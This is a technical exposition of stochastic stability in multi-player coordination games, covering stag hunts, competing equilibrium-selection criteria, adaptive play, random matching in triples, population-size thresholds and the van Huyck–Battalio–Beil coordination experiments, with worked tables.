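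The effect grows with the size of the group. Suppose that all g hunters must cooperate, that each then receives 2, and that a hare is worth 1. A stag hunter earns 2x^(g−1) on average, so the threshold is the share x at which x^(g−1) = 1/2. The counts below are for a population of 60:

| Group size g | Threshold x* | Mistakes from all-hare to all-stag | Mistakes from all-stag to all-hare |
|---|---|---|---|
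| 2 | 0.50 | 31 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 43 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 49 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 51 | 10 |

With pairs, hare is stochastically stable because establishing the stag hunt takes one more mistake than ending it, and that difference arises only because a hunter cannot be matched with himself. With groups of five and the same rewards to each hunter, establishing the stag hunt takes five times as many mistakes as ending it. Stag does worse because the hunt needs everyone to cooperate, so one hare hunter spoils it for the other four. If each hunter's payoff instead comes from a single random group, stag can be stochastically stable in groups of five too, provided the population is large enough.

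### Criteria that agree only for pairs

For two-player coordination games, the main criteria for choosing between equilibria all favor the same strategy. With three or more players, they can favor different strategies. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) compares four of these criteria in stag hunts with any number of players. This section restates each one for a general coordination game.

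- Werner Güth compares what a single player would lose by deviating from each equilibrium, which means A if a > c. The payoffs in mixed groups play no part.
- John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's risk dominance, in its general form, asks what a player should do before knowing which equilibrium will be played. An outside observer supposes that each player expects the co-players to act in unison, all choosing A with some probability p and all choosing B otherwise, and that every value of p is equally likely. Such a player chooses A if pa > (1 − p)c, which happens with probability a/(a + c). The risk-dominant strategy is the best reply to co-players who independently choose A with this probability.
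- van Damme and Carlsson suppose that hunters observe the value of a hare with a small error. A hunter who is just undecided cannot tell whether the others have seen higher or lower values, so the number of others who hunt stag is equally likely to be anything from 0 to g − 1. A is then the better choice if the plain average of its leads is positive, which for three players means a > b + c.
- Güth and Kalkofen compare how much doubt about the others each equilibrium can withstand. This leads to co-players who choose A with probability one half, and so to the average-payoff result, a > 2b + c for three players.

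With two players, A's leads are −c and a, and all four conditions reduce to a > c. For three players, Harsanyi and Selten's condition becomes a³ > 2abc + c³. Kim derived this formula, and Bukowski and Miękisz compare it with the basin rule. In their example, a = 4, b = 1 and c = 3. A is risk-dominant, because 64 is more than 24 + 27, but the threshold is 0.535, so B has the larger basin. Risk dominance tests the function w at a/(a + c), here 0.571, and the basin rule tests it at one half, so the two criteria disagree whenever the threshold falls between these points.

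The gap becomes wide in the stag hunt that needs every hunter. If a hare is worth 1, the table gives the share of the stag that each hunter must receive before a criterion favors stag:

| Group size g | Deviation losses | Risk dominance | Small errors about payoffs | Co-players who mix half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.62 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.15 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.63 | 5 | 16 |

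When a stag is worth 21 and a hare 2, each hunter's share of the stag is 3.5 times the value of a hare. Three of the four criteria therefore favor stag, but the average-payoff model does not. Half-and-half mixing is demanding because, if four co-players each toss a coin, all four choose stag only once in 16 times. Treating every number of stag hunters as equally likely makes full cooperation far more common. The same equal weighting appears in models of weak selection, where payoffs only slightly affect who gets copied.

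These criteria differ because each rests on a different assumption about how the co-players' choices are related. These assumptions matter only when there is more than one co-player, so "risk-dominant" needs a definition whenever a group has more than two members. Many authors use the term for the half-and-half rule, which matches average payoffs, but Harsanyi and Selten's general theory defines it differently.

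### Adaptive play and the memory of who did what

In the average-payoff model, the state of the population is the number of A players. Young's adaptive play instead uses a record of past play. In the version that Maruta and Okada study, g players with fixed roles play the game together in every period, and the record shows what each of them did in the last T periods. Each player draws a random sample of s of these periods, with s no more than half of T, and chooses a best reply to it, except for occasional mistakes. In larger groups, this process no longer has to agree with the average-payoff model, because how mistakes are spread across periods now matters as well as their number.

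The unanimity game shows why. Everyone receives α if all choose A, β if all choose B, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that four players have settled on A and that one of them mistakenly plays B in s periods running. The other three may then draw samples in which they always face one B player and two A players. Both A and B earn nothing against these opponents, so the three may switch to B. Once they have played B for long enough, B is also the best reply for the original deviator. The population has moved from all-A to all-B after s mistakes, whatever α and β are, and it can move back in the same way.

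The alternative is to pack the mistakes into fewer periods, with all three co-players choosing B at once. A player then has a positive reason to switch, and for g players the cost is (g − 1)sα/(α + β). This route is cheaper only if β is large enough compared with α. Maruta and Okada (2006), in *Multiple Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games*, conclude that both equilibria are stochastically stable if

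β ≤ (g − 2)α and α ≤ (g − 2)β.

For three players these conditions hold only if α = β. For four players they hold whenever neither equilibrium's payoff is more than twice the other's, and this range widens with each additional player. If the payoff is 1 at all-A and 1.9 at all-B, four players in adaptive play spend a positive share of time at each equilibrium in the long run, even though everyone would be better off at all-B. For the same payoffs in a large population, the average-payoff model selects all-B, with a threshold of 0.55.

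A single population has no state that corresponds to the persistent lone deviator. If a quarter of a large population plays B, a player with three co-players faces exactly one B player only 42 per cent of the time. Another 42 per cent of the time, all three co-players play A, and A then earns its full payoff. The tie on which the switch depends is never certain. It can be certain if each role has its own population, because everyone in one population may then play B while everyone in the others plays A. In 1998, Young found several stochastically stable equilibria in such a model. The condition there is even more permissive, since the larger payoff may be up to (g − 2)^(g−1) times the smaller one, or eight times for four players.

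Maruta and Okada (2007), in *Multiplicity and Sensitivity of Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games*, find that breaking the ties in the unanimity game with small payoffs does not restore the single-population result. Suppose A also pays 0.01 to each of its players when two or three of the four choose it, while unanimous play still pays 1 for A and 1.9 for B. One player switching to A then gives the others a strict incentive to follow, but one player switching to B does not. All-A becomes the only stochastically stable equilibrium, although it pays barely half as much as all-B. If B paid the extra 0.01 instead, only all-B would be stochastically stable. In the average-payoff model, an extra payoff this small barely moves the threshold, and all-B remains stochastically stable in both cases.

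Maruta and Okada's 2009 paper generalizes this as a balance between the size and the depth of a basin. Size is measured by m, the number of co-players who must choose A before A becomes a best reply, and A has the larger basin if m is at most (g − 1)/2. Depth depends on how much players lose by deviating. A larger basin makes all-A stochastically stable only if it is also deep enough. Among other things, the loss from deviating at all-B must be at most (g − m − 1)/m times the loss from deviating at all-A. The games that split into two-player games are exactly those in which each co-player who makes the same choice adds a fixed amount to a player's payoff. In these games, size and depth favor the same strategy, the one with the larger amount, and it is the only stochastically stable one.

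Both equilibria can be stochastically stable even when a policy doesn't need unanimous support. Suppose a committee of g members chooses between two policies, a policy goes ahead only if at least q members support it, with q more than half of g, and only its supporters benefit. Among the games of this kind that allow a simple analysis, the 2006 paper shows that both equilibria are stochastically stable for whole ranges of payoffs if and only if q > (g + 3)/2. A committee of six that needs five votes satisfies the condition. Two dissenters can block a policy, and a third would still leave the alternative two votes short. With a quota of four, blocking a policy takes three dissenters, and one more vote would carry the alternative, so no deadlock leaves everyone indifferent.

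When players prefer different equilibria, the player who is easiest to persuade to switch can matter more than the majority. In a three-player unanimity game from the same paper, all-A pays the players 7, 4 and 4, and all-B pays them 3, 9 and 9. Two of the three strongly prefer all-B, and Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance also favors it, but all-A is the only stochastically stable equilibrium. Leaving all-B takes about 0.60s mistakes, enough to make the player who gets only 3 there switch to A, while leaving all-A takes about 0.62s. If two more players with payoffs of 4 and 9 join the game, both equilibria are stochastically stable.

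As Maruta and Okada (2012) emphasize in *Stochastically stable equilibria in n-person binary coordination games*, the single-population model therefore cannot represent the pattern of best replies to particular combinations of choices, and adaptive play depends sharply on that pattern. How much this omission matters depends on who is playing. When a handful of firms are settling on a technical standard, they know which of them has been holding out, and they can remember one stubborn firm for years. In a large population of interchangeable hunters, nobody has a fixed role, and a hunter who keeps making a mistake meets different companions each time.

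## Random matching in groups of three or more

A hunter's payoff depends on which companions he happens to meet, and the average-payoff model ignores this variation. Kamiński and colleagues included it by extending the random matching that Robson and Vega-Redondo had studied in pairs to groups of three. They worked out which states are stochastically stable in every class of three-player game with two strategies, except in cases of exact ties. In pairwise coordination games, the efficient strategy is always selected if the population is large enough. In groups of three it usually is, but it can lose out if B-players get a high enough payoff in mixed groups, and in some games all-A and all-B are both stochastically stable.

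### Payoffs in random triples

In each period, chance sorts the n players, with n a multiple of 3, into n/3 triples, and each triple plays the game once. Let p be the number of triples with two A-players and one B-player, and q the number with one A-player and two B-players. These mixed triples contain 2p + q of the z A-players, and the other z − 2p − q play among themselves. As before, a1, b1 and c1 are the payoffs to an A-player with two, one and no co-players who choose A, and a2, b2 and c2 are the payoffs to a B-player in the same three situations. The mean payoffs are then

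π_A = [a1(z − 2p − q) + 2b1p + c1q] / z

π_B = [a2p + 2b2q + c2(n − z − p − 2q)] / (n − z).

In the hunt that needs all three hunters, the three split a stag worth 6, while a hare is worth 1. Six stag hunters in a population of 60 average 2 when they fill two triples, 1 when they fill only one, and 0 when they fill none. Hare hunters always get 1, so the six stag hunters can earn more than, the same as, or less than hare hunters. If payoffs were averaged over all possible triples, the stag hunters would get about 0.01.

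Each player then revises independently with probability τ. All n players may revise in the same period, so the whole population can switch to a strategy that is ahead for just one period. This is extremely unlikely in a large population (with 60 players and τ = 1/2, the chance is about one in 10¹⁸), but, like an unlikely draw of partners, it requires no mistakes. The mistake-free process therefore always ends at all-A or all-B, and we only need to count the mistakes required to move between these two states.

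### Why an efficient strategy usually wins

Kamiński and colleagues prove that in a coordination game (a > 0 and c > 0) where A is efficient (a1 > c2), all-A is the only stochastically stable state if a1 > b2 and n is large enough. The condition a1 > b2 means that a B-player matched with one A-player and one other B-player earns less than each player earns at all-A.

The proof follows Robson and Vega-Redondo's argument for pairs. Adding the same number to all six payoffs does not change any comparison, so we can assume they are all positive.

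If the number k of A-players is large enough, some matching gives them a higher average payoff than the B-players. When k is a multiple of 3, the A-players may all play among themselves and earn a1, while the B-players earn c2, which is less. If k leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, the best matching puts one pair of A-players with a B-player. If it leaves a remainder of 1, the best matching has two such pairs, each with a B-player. At most four A-players therefore earn b1 instead of a1, and the A-players average at least a1(k − 4)/k. The B-players average at most the larger of a2 and c2. Both a2 and c2 are below a1, and a1(k − 4)/k approaches a1 as k grows, so there is a threshold k* at or above which the A-players can be ahead. Since k* does not depend on the population size n, k* mistakes are enough to move a population of any size from all-B to all-A.

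Now put k* B-players into a population of A-players. Each of them can share a triple with at most two A-players, so at least n − 3k* of the n − k* A-players sit in triples of their own and earn a1. No B-player can earn more than f, the largest of a2, b2 and c2. The A-players are therefore ahead in every possible matching if

a1(n − 3k*) / (n − k*) > f, which means n > k*(3a1 − f) / (a1 − f).

The condition a1 > b2 matters here, because without it f would exceed a1 and no population would be large enough. (Kamiński and colleagues write n − 2k* where n − 3k* belongs, as if each B-player could sit with only one A-player. Their bound on n is therefore too low, but the theorem stands.)

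When there are k* or fewer B-players, A always does better, so the mutants can only die out. Leaving all-A takes at least k* + 1 mistakes and reaching it takes at most k*, so the tree with the fewest mistakes is rooted at all-A, which is therefore stochastically stable.

In the hunt with a stag worth 6 and a hare worth 1, k* is 9 and the theorem covers populations of 48 or more. The numbers of mistakes needed to establish and to end the stag hunt differ by more than the proof requires. With 60 hunters, three mistakes can establish it, because three stag hunters who meet earn 2 each while everyone else earns 1. Ending it takes 13 mistakes, with each of the 13 hare hunters in a different triple, so that 26 stag hunters earn nothing. When everyone meets everyone, establishing the stag hunt takes 43 mistakes and ending it takes 18, so hunting hare is stochastically stable instead.

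### The cost of a transition in groups of any size

Kamiński and colleagues handle the remaining classes one at a time, but a single rule covers them all and extends to groups of any size g. Let A(k) be the payoff to an A-player in a group that contains k A-players, counting that player, and let B(k) be the payoff to a B-player in a group that contains k B-players. A uniform population earns A(g) or B(g). In triples,

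A(1) = c1, A(2) = b1, A(3) = a1 and B(1) = a2, B(2) = b2, B(3) = c2.

If n is large, the minimum number of mutations needed to go from all-B to all-A is the smallest k for which A(k) > B(g). If no k from 1 to g satisfies this, the number grows in proportion to n. Swapping A and B gives the number needed to go from all-A to all-B. This holds when no two of these payoffs are equal and all players may revise their strategies in the same period.

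To see that k mistakes are enough, suppose that k players in an all-B population switch to A and are randomly matched into one group. Each earns A(k). At most g − 1 B-players share their group, and all other B-players earn B(g), so the B-players' average payoff is arbitrarily close to B(g) in a large enough population. A-players therefore earn more on average, and if everyone now revises, the population moves to all-A without another mistake.

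Fewer than k mutants are not enough, however they are spread across groups. In a group with j mutants, each earns A(j). Since j is below k, and k is the smallest number that works, A(j) is below B(g). The mutants' average payoff is therefore also below B(g). The B-players' average is again close to B(g), so B is ahead in every matching. Spreading the mistakes over several periods doesn't help either, because while B is ahead, players switch to A only by mistake, so there are never more A-players than there have been mistakes.

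The remaining case is that no k works. Let M be the largest of the payoffs A(1), …, A(g). Since M is below B(g), the A-players can get ahead only if the matching lowers the B-players' average payoff to M or less. B-players in all-B groups earn B(g), so at least a fixed share of all B-players must be matched with A-players. The m A-players can be matched with at most (g − 1)m B-players, so m must be at least a fixed fraction of n.

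The rule explains why random matching tends to favor efficient strategies. If A is efficient, A(g) exceeds B(g), so g mutants, enough to fill one group, can establish it in a population of any size. In a large population, all-A can fail to be selected only if B-players in some mixed group earn more than anyone earns at all-A. Otherwise, the number of mistakes needed to leave all-A grows with n, and all-A is selected.

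In a pairwise coordination game such a group cannot exist. A mixed pair has only one B-player, who earns c, and c < a because (A, A) is an equilibrium. This is why Robson and Vega-Redondo's theorem needs no condition on the payoffs in mixed pairs. In a triple with two B-players and one A-player, each B-player can profit from the A-player and help the other B-player, and no equilibrium condition limits what the two of them earn.

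In the stag hunt as Kamiński and colleagues first describe it, the players who join split the stag if there are at least k of them, and everyone else takes a hare. If each share is worth more than a hare even when the whole group joins, then by the rule, establishing the hunt takes k mistakes. Ending it takes a number of mistakes that grows with n, because a hare is worth less than a share of the stag and its value doesn't depend on what the other players do. The stag hunt is therefore stochastically stable in large populations for groups of any size, even when the hunt fails if a single member drops out.

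As with pairs, these costs stay the same if players play any finite number of rounds before anyone revises, because the theorem of Ellison and colleagues does not assume that players meet in pairs.

### The five cases for triples

Bukowski and Miękisz's three classes of game, which depend on the signs of a and c, split into five cases under random matching:

| Payoffs | Mistakes from all-B to all-A | Mistakes from all-A to all-B | Stochastically stable |
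|---|---|---|---|
| a > 0, c > 0, a1 > c2, and b2 < a1 | 2 or 3 | Grows with n | All-A |
| a > 0, c > 0, a1 > c2, b2 > a1 and b1 < c2 | 3 | 2 | All-B |
| a > 0, c > 0, a1 > c2, b2 > a1 and b1 > c2 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| a > 0 > c | 1 | 2 or more | All-A |
| a < 0, c < 0 | 1 | 1 | Both |

The top three rows are coordination games in which A is the efficient strategy. If B is efficient, the same rows apply with the names exchanged. A lone mutant always fails in these games because c1 < c2 and a2 < a1, so leaving either all-A or all-B takes at least two mutants. Two A-players who meet are enough to move the population away from all-B if b1 > c2, and otherwise it takes three. Two B-players who meet are enough to move it away from all-A if b2 > a1. Otherwise even three are not enough, because three B-players who meet earn c2, which is less than a1.

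In the fourth row, a lone A-player among B-players earns c1, more than the c2 that the others earn, so one mistake is enough to move the population from all-B to all-A. A lone B-player among A-players earns too little to spread, so returning to all-B takes at least two mistakes. In the last row, a lone mutant earns more than the residents in both all-A and all-B populations.

Kamiński and colleagues write in their introduction that only one strategy is stochastically stable in games with several evolutionarily stable ones, but the third row, which comes from their own theorem, is an exception. The rule for transition costs cannot separate the two states in that row, so the long-run shares depend on how many ways there are to make the two mistakes. If everyone revises in every period, the population moves from one state to the other when two players in the same triple make mistakes at once.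 There are n/3 triples with three pairs in each, so the probability is about nε² per period in both directions. The population therefore spends half its time at all-A and half at all-B for any six payoffs that meet the conditions in the row, provided n is large.

### Two robbers and a victim

In the second row, random matching selects the strategy that makes everyone worse off. An invented game shows how this happens. Three people meet, and each is either honest or a robber. One robber cannot overpower two honest people and gets nothing, though they lose something in dealing with him. Two robbers can overpower one honest person.

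| | Two honest companions | One honest companion | No honest companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (A) | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Robber (B) | 0 | 16 | 12 |

All-honest and all-robber are both equilibria, and everyone is better off if all are honest. The payoff differences are a = 15, b = 5 and c = 1. With these numbers, all four criteria that van Damme and Carlsson compare favor honesty, and so does the average-payoff model. In a population of 60, it takes 27 mistakes to move from all-robber to all-honest and 34 to move back.

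With random triples, two mutations are enough to move the population from honesty to robbery, while the reverse takes three. Two robbers who appear in an honest population and land in the same triple earn 16 each, while the honest people average just under 15. Honesty can spread among robbers only if three honest people meet, because two would earn 11 against the robbers' 12. All-robber is therefore the only stochastically stable state. If everyone revises in every period, honesty breaks down with probability about 60ε² per period and recovers with probability about 20ε³, so the population is honest about ε/3 of the time. At ε = 0.001, honesty lasts about 17,000 periods on average and robbery about 50 million.

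The 58 honest people become robbers by imitating robbers who earned 16, but robbers earn that much only while there are honest people to rob. Once everybody has switched, they all earn 12. The robbers were also lucky. Two robbers among 58 honest people meet with probability 2/59 and otherwise get nothing, so each can expect about 0.5. The efficient strategy can also spread by luck, but then a full group of mutants earns exactly what the whole population will earn after the switch.

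The triples suggest that random matching favors whichever strategy needs the smaller cluster of players to do better than the other, even though in pairs it can appear to favor efficiency. Efficiency helps only because a full group of efficient players always does better. Suppose four robbers in a group of ten can overpower the other six and earn more than honest people do, while honest people do better than robbers only in groups without robbers. Then four mistakes can end honesty, but it takes ten mistakes to restore it.

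The result also depends on a part of the payoffs that players cannot influence. If everyone with exactly one honest companion receives a bonus of 2, whatever they play themselves, nobody's best reply changes, and neither do a, b and c. Under random matching, however, two honest people who meet now earn 13, more than the 12 of an all-robber population, so the number of mutations needed to reach honesty falls to 2 and both states become stochastically stable. If everyone with exactly one honest companion is instead fined 2, two robbers with a victim earn 14, less than the 15 of an all-honest population, and honesty becomes the only stochastically stable state.

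| Change for players with one honest companion | Mistakes from robbery to honesty | Mistakes from honesty to robbery | Stochastically stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 2 | 3 | 22 | All-honest |
| None | 3 | 2 | All-robber |
| Bonus of 2 | 2 | 2 | Both |

These costs are for 60 players. With average payoffs, the costs are 27 and 34 in all three versions. A similar bonus reversed the outcome of the pairwise stag hunt by making the other equilibrium the efficient one. Here honesty is the efficient equilibrium in all three versions, and all three outcomes still occur.

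How seriously we should take the result that honesty loses depends on whether people would really copy in this way. The model assumes that they see only the average earnings of the two strategies. If they could also see where the robbers' money came from, they would know that there would be less of it once everyone switched to robbery.

### Where the mixed equilibrium goes

In the games in the last two rows of the table, a single mutant can invade at least one uniform state, and many of these games have a stable mixture of A and B. Under random matching with n fixed, the long-run share of time the population spends at that mixture goes to zero as ε goes to zero.

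In one three-player game, A-players earn 1, 0 and 1 with two, one and no A co-players, and B-players earn 0, 2 and 0. If everyone meets everyone in a large population, B earns more when the share of A lies between 21 and 79 per cent, and A earns more outside that range. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts with some A-players but fewer than 79 per cent settles at 21 per cent, and one that starts above 79 per cent goes to all-A. In random triples, a lone A-player earns 1 while the B-players average almost nothing, so one mistake can move the population from all-B to all-A. Leaving all-A takes two mistakes, since two B-players who meet earn 2 each. All-A is therefore the only stochastically stable state, although the mixture with 21 per cent A attracts almost four fifths of the possible starting points under the replicator equation.

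The size of these basins can matter in other models. Miȩkisz, Matuszak and Poleszczuk (2014), in *Stochastic Stability in Three-Player Games with Time Delays*, study finite populations with the same equilibria: a stable mixture, an unstable mixture and a stable pure strategy. They find that if the two stable equilibria have basins of equal size, an arbitrarily small time delay makes the pure one stochastically stable. If the mixture has the larger basin, the delay must reach a critical length to do this. In the random-triple model, the mixture cannot be stochastically stable even if its basin is much larger.

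The reason is that a population needs a mistake to leave a uniform state but not to leave a mixture. However strongly selection pushes the population back toward the mixture, one strategy will eventually be ahead in a period when every player of the other strategy happens to revise. The population then becomes uniform, and nobody can copy the missing strategy until a mistake brings it back.

Let L be the average time that the population takes to become uniform after a mistake has reintroduced the missing strategy, and W the average wait for such a mistake. W is about 1/(nτε), because each of the n players revises with probability τ and then slips with probability ε. If a single mutant is enough to upset both uniform states, the population spends a share of about

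L / (L + W)

of its time away from them. L hardly depends on ε when ε is small, but W grows without limit as ε goes to zero, so this share vanishes. Suppose that L is a million periods. If mistakes come once in a thousand periods, the population is mixed 99.9 per cent of the time. If they come once in a trillion periods, it is mixed for one millionth of the time.

This explains the odd result in the last row of the table, where a and c are both negative. Neither strategy is evolutionarily stable, yet all-A and all-B are the only stochastically stable states. If everyone revises in every period, the population switches from one state to the other whenever a player mutates. With 60 players and ε = 0.001, that happens about every 17 periods, and in the long run the population spends half its time in each state. Stochastic stability usually indicates which state is harder to upset, but here a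 single mutation upsets either one. Both states have positive weight only because selection cannot act when everyone plays the same strategy. Biologists know the same effect as the loss of variation in small populations, where chance can eliminate a type that selection would have preserved.

If a population's mutation rate is known, comparing L with W is therefore more informative than taking the limit. L can be very large in a large population where few players revise at a time, because all the players of one strategy must then switch within a short time, against selection. Such a population stays near its mixture for as long as anyone is likely to observe it, unless mistakes are even rarer than that run of switches. Kamiński and colleagues expect that the long-run behavior may differ if the population grows to infinity before the mutation rate goes to zero.

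## How population size and group size change the result

As before, the whole population can revise in a single period. In a large population, a stag hunt that needs three hunters survives a few mistakes because most triples contain nobody who made one. With only two triples, two mistakes can spoil both hunts, and the strategy that wins in a large population then loses. We can find the population size at which the winner changes by counting mistakes exactly.

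### How many hunters a stag hunt needs

In the earlier hunt that needs all three hunters, where a share of the stag is worth 2 and a hare 1, establishing stag hunting takes three mistakes in a population of any size.

The number of mistakes needed to end the state where everyone hunts stag depends on n. It is smallest when the m players who hunt hare by mistake land in m different triples. Then n − 3m of the n − m stag hunters still earn 2 and the rest earn 0, so the stag hunters' average is 2(n − 3m)/(n − m). This is below the hare hunters' payoff of 1 when m > n/5.

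| Hunters n | Mistakes from all-hare to all-stag | Mistakes from all-stag to all-hare | Stochastically stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | All-hare |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | All-hare |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | All-hare |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | Both |
| 15 | 3 | 4 | All-stag |
| 60 | 3 | 13 | All-stag |

Kamiński and colleagues cite the first row as evidence that stochastic stability depends on the number of players. Three hunters form a single triple, so everyone meets everyone and the random-matching and average-payoff models are the same. The stochastically stable strategies in the two models begin to differ only when there are enough triples for some to contain no one who made a mistake. The general theorem for triples applies to this hunt when there are at least 48 hunters, but the exact count shows that 15 are enough.

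With 12 hunters, the population spends a positive share of the time in each state. Three hunters who slip establish the stag hunt if they are in the same triple and end it if they are in three different triples. However the hunters are matched, there are 4 ways to choose three from the same triple and 108 ways to choose three from different triples. If everyone revises in every period, the population therefore hunts stag 4/112 of the time, or 3.6 per cent, as ε goes to zero.

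The same count works for groups of any size g. Suppose all g members must cooperate, each then earns s, and a hare is worth 1, with s > 1. Establishing the hunt takes g mistakes. With m hare hunters in m different groups, the stag hunters average s(n − gm)/(n − m), which is below 1 when

m > n(s − 1)/(sg − 1).

All-stag is the only stochastically stable state if ending the hunt takes more than g mistakes, which means

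n ≥ g(sg − 1)/(s − 1) = g² + g(g − 1)/(s − 1).

For s = 2 the results are:

| Group size g | All-hare alone, up to n = | Both, at n = | All-stag alone, from n = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| 5 | 35 | 40 | 45 |

The required population grows roughly with the square of the group size because larger groups need more people to start a hunt, and each deserter ruins it for more companions. A more valuable stag lowers the required population, but not below g². The g² term does not depend on s, since g mistakes can spoil g groups, which is every group in a population of g². In triples, nine hunters are too few for all-stag to be the only stable state, even if a share of the stag is worth a million hares. If a share is worth barely more than a hare, the second term dominates. Groups of ten need 190 hunters at s = 2 and 1,000 at s = 1.1.

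All-stag can be the only stochastically stable state in a smaller population if the hunt can succeed without every member of the group. Suppose two hunters out of three can bring down the stag, which is worth 6, and those who join split it. Two mistakes are then enough to establish the hunt, and a single deserter doesn't spoil it, since the other two get 3 each. Ending it takes two hare hunters in each of more than n/4 triples. With six hunters that is four mistakes, so all-stag is the only stochastically stable state. If the hunt needs all three members, the same result requires 15 hunters.

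### Deviators who hurt others more than themselves

In pairs, Miękisz proves that the risk-dominant strategy B is stochastically stable, although A is efficient, whenever

n < (2a − c − b)/(a − c).

The proof compares how many mistakes it takes to leave all-A and all-B. One mistake is enough to leave all-A if the lone B-player earns more than the A-players do on average. The B-player earns c, its partner earns b, and the other n − 2 players earn a, so this requires c > [a(n − 2) + b]/(n − 1), and solving for n gives the condition. Leaving all-B takes two mistakes, as in the pairwise stag hunt.

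We can also write the bound as 1 + (a − b)/(a − c). By deviating, the B-player lowers his own payoff by a − c and his partner's by a − b. The partner's loss lowers the A-players' average by (a − b)/(n − 1). In a small population, this drop can exceed the deviator's own loss, so he ends up ahead of the average despite being worse off. Biologists call such behavior spite, and it is advantageous only when the victim is a noticeable share of the deviator's competitors.

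The bound grows without limit as c approaches a. Suppose a = 3, b = 0, c = 2.9 and d = 2.5. Then A is efficient, B is risk-dominant, and the bound is 3.1/0.1 = 31. If one player in an all-A population of n = 30 switches to B, the remaining A-players average 84/29, or about 2.897, just under the deviator's 2.9. At n = 32 they average 90/31, or about 2.903, so one deviator is no longer enough to move the population away from A.

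Two deviators with different partners are enough to move the population out of all-A as long as 3(n − 4)/(n − 2) is below 2.9, which holds up to n = 60. Establishing A also takes two mistakes, so both states are stochastically stable from 32 to 60 players. From 62 players on, leaving all-A takes at least three mistakes, and only all-A is stable. In every such game, only all-B is stable below the bound, both states are stable from the bound up to twice the bound, and only all-A is stable from there on.

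If everyone revises in every period, the long-run share of time at all-A, in the limit as ε goes to zero, falls from 3.2 per cent with 32 players to 1.7 per cent with 60, then jumps to 100 per cent with 62. From 32 to 60 players, two mistakes move the population from all-B to all-A if the two players meet, and from all-A to all-B if they don't. Any two players meet with probability 1/(n − 1), so the share of time at all-A is also 1/(n − 1). At ε = 0.001, however, a population of 64 still spends more than half its time at all-B.

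In triples, Kamiński and colleagues find a similar effect when the deviators need a partner. In their theorem, A is the efficient strategy of a coordination game (a1 > c2), and two A-players who meet earn less than an all-B population (b1 < c2). All-B is then stochastically stable if

[a1(n − 3) + c1]/(n − 2) < b2 < a1.

The left side is the average payoff of the A-players when one of them shares a triple with two B-players. That A-player earns c1 and the rest earn a1. Each B-player earns b2, which is less than a1, but the B-players are ahead if the payoff of c1 lowers the A-players' average below b2. This happens when n < 2 + (a1 − c1)/(a1 − b2).

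Suppose that a1 = 10, b1 = c1 = 0, a2 = 5, b2 = 9.9 and c2 = 5. The bound on population size is then 2 + 10/0.1 = 102. With 99 players, two B-players in the same triple earn 9.9 each, while the 97 A-players earn 960/97, or about 9.897, on average. Two mistakes can therefore move the population from all-A to all-B. Moving back takes three, because three A-players must meet in one triple, so all-B is stochastically stable.

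With 102 players, the A-players average exactly 9.9, so two mistakes only produce a tie. A third B-player has no partner and at best earns 5 in another triple, which lowers the B-players' average to 8.27. Leaving all-A therefore takes four mistakes, enough for two pairs of B-players, while returning to it takes three. Adding a single triple to the population changes the only stable state from all-B to all-A, and there is no population size in between at which both are stable.

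Small populations can also reverse the result for games in which A is the only evolutionarily stable pure strategy. Kamiński and colleagues point out that for a fixed n, suitable payoffs put B ahead in every mixed state and every matching. Here is such a game:

| Co-players who choose A | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| A earns | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| B earns | 1 | 6 | 3 |

With six players, a lone A-player earns 4, but the two B-players in his triple earn 6 each, which raises the B-players' average to 4.2. A lone B-player earns 1, and the two A-players in his triple lose enough to bring the A-players' average down to 0.8. One mistake is therefore enough to leave all-A, but returning takes mistakes by all six players. With nine players, a lone A-player still earns 4, which is now more than the B-players' average of 3.75, and a lone B-player still earns 1, which is now less than the A-players'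 average of 1.25. It then takes one mistake to reach all-A and two to leave it.

### Coordination in the laboratory

Economists have studied group size in coordination games with paid volunteers. In the experiments of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, each person chose an effort from 1 to 7, without communicating, and earned in dollars

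0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chose effort 7, each player earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 while someone else in the group chose 1 earned $0.10. Every effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reduces the game to two effort levels and gets a stag hunt with payoffs 2, 0 and 1. Any two of the seven levels give the same stag hunt, apart from the units and an added constant.

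The subjects were Texas A&M University undergraduates in sets of 14 to 16. Each set first played as one group for ten periods, and after each period the subjects learned only the group's lowest effort. Some sets then played a version in which effort cost nothing, then the original game again, and finally the game in pairs. The pairs stayed together in some sets and changed every period in others.

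The large groups began optimistically, with 31 per cent of subjects choosing an effort of 7 in the first period and 2 per cent choosing 1 (Crawford 1997, *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*). After the third period the lowest effort was 1 in all seven sessions, and by the tenth period 72 per cent of subjects chose it. When effort became free, 96 per cent chose 7 by the fifth period, but 84 per cent were choosing 1 within five periods of the cost returning.

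Pairs behaved differently. Of the 14 fixed pairs, 12 reached the highest effort. Subjects who changed partners drifted without a clear trend.

We can compare these results with the mistake counts for copying the higher earner, with only a high and a low effort:

| Design | Population | Mistakes from low to high | Mistakes from high to low | Stochastically stable | What subjects did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
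| One large group | 14 to 16 | 14 to 16 | 1 | Low | Fell to the lowest effort |
| Fixed pairs | 2 | 2 | 1 | Low | Mostly reached the highest effort |
| Changing pairs | 14 to 16 | 2 | 5 or 6 | High | No clear trend |

Only the large groups behaved as the model predicts. The two designs with pairs differ in population size but not in group size, so they come closest to testing the thresholds in n. The fixed pairs did better than the changing ones, the opposite of what the thresholds predict. Crawford's explanation is that members of a fixed pair have a motive to influence what their partner will do later, which the model leaves out. Members of changing pairs lack this motive, so they lack this reason to invest in high effort.

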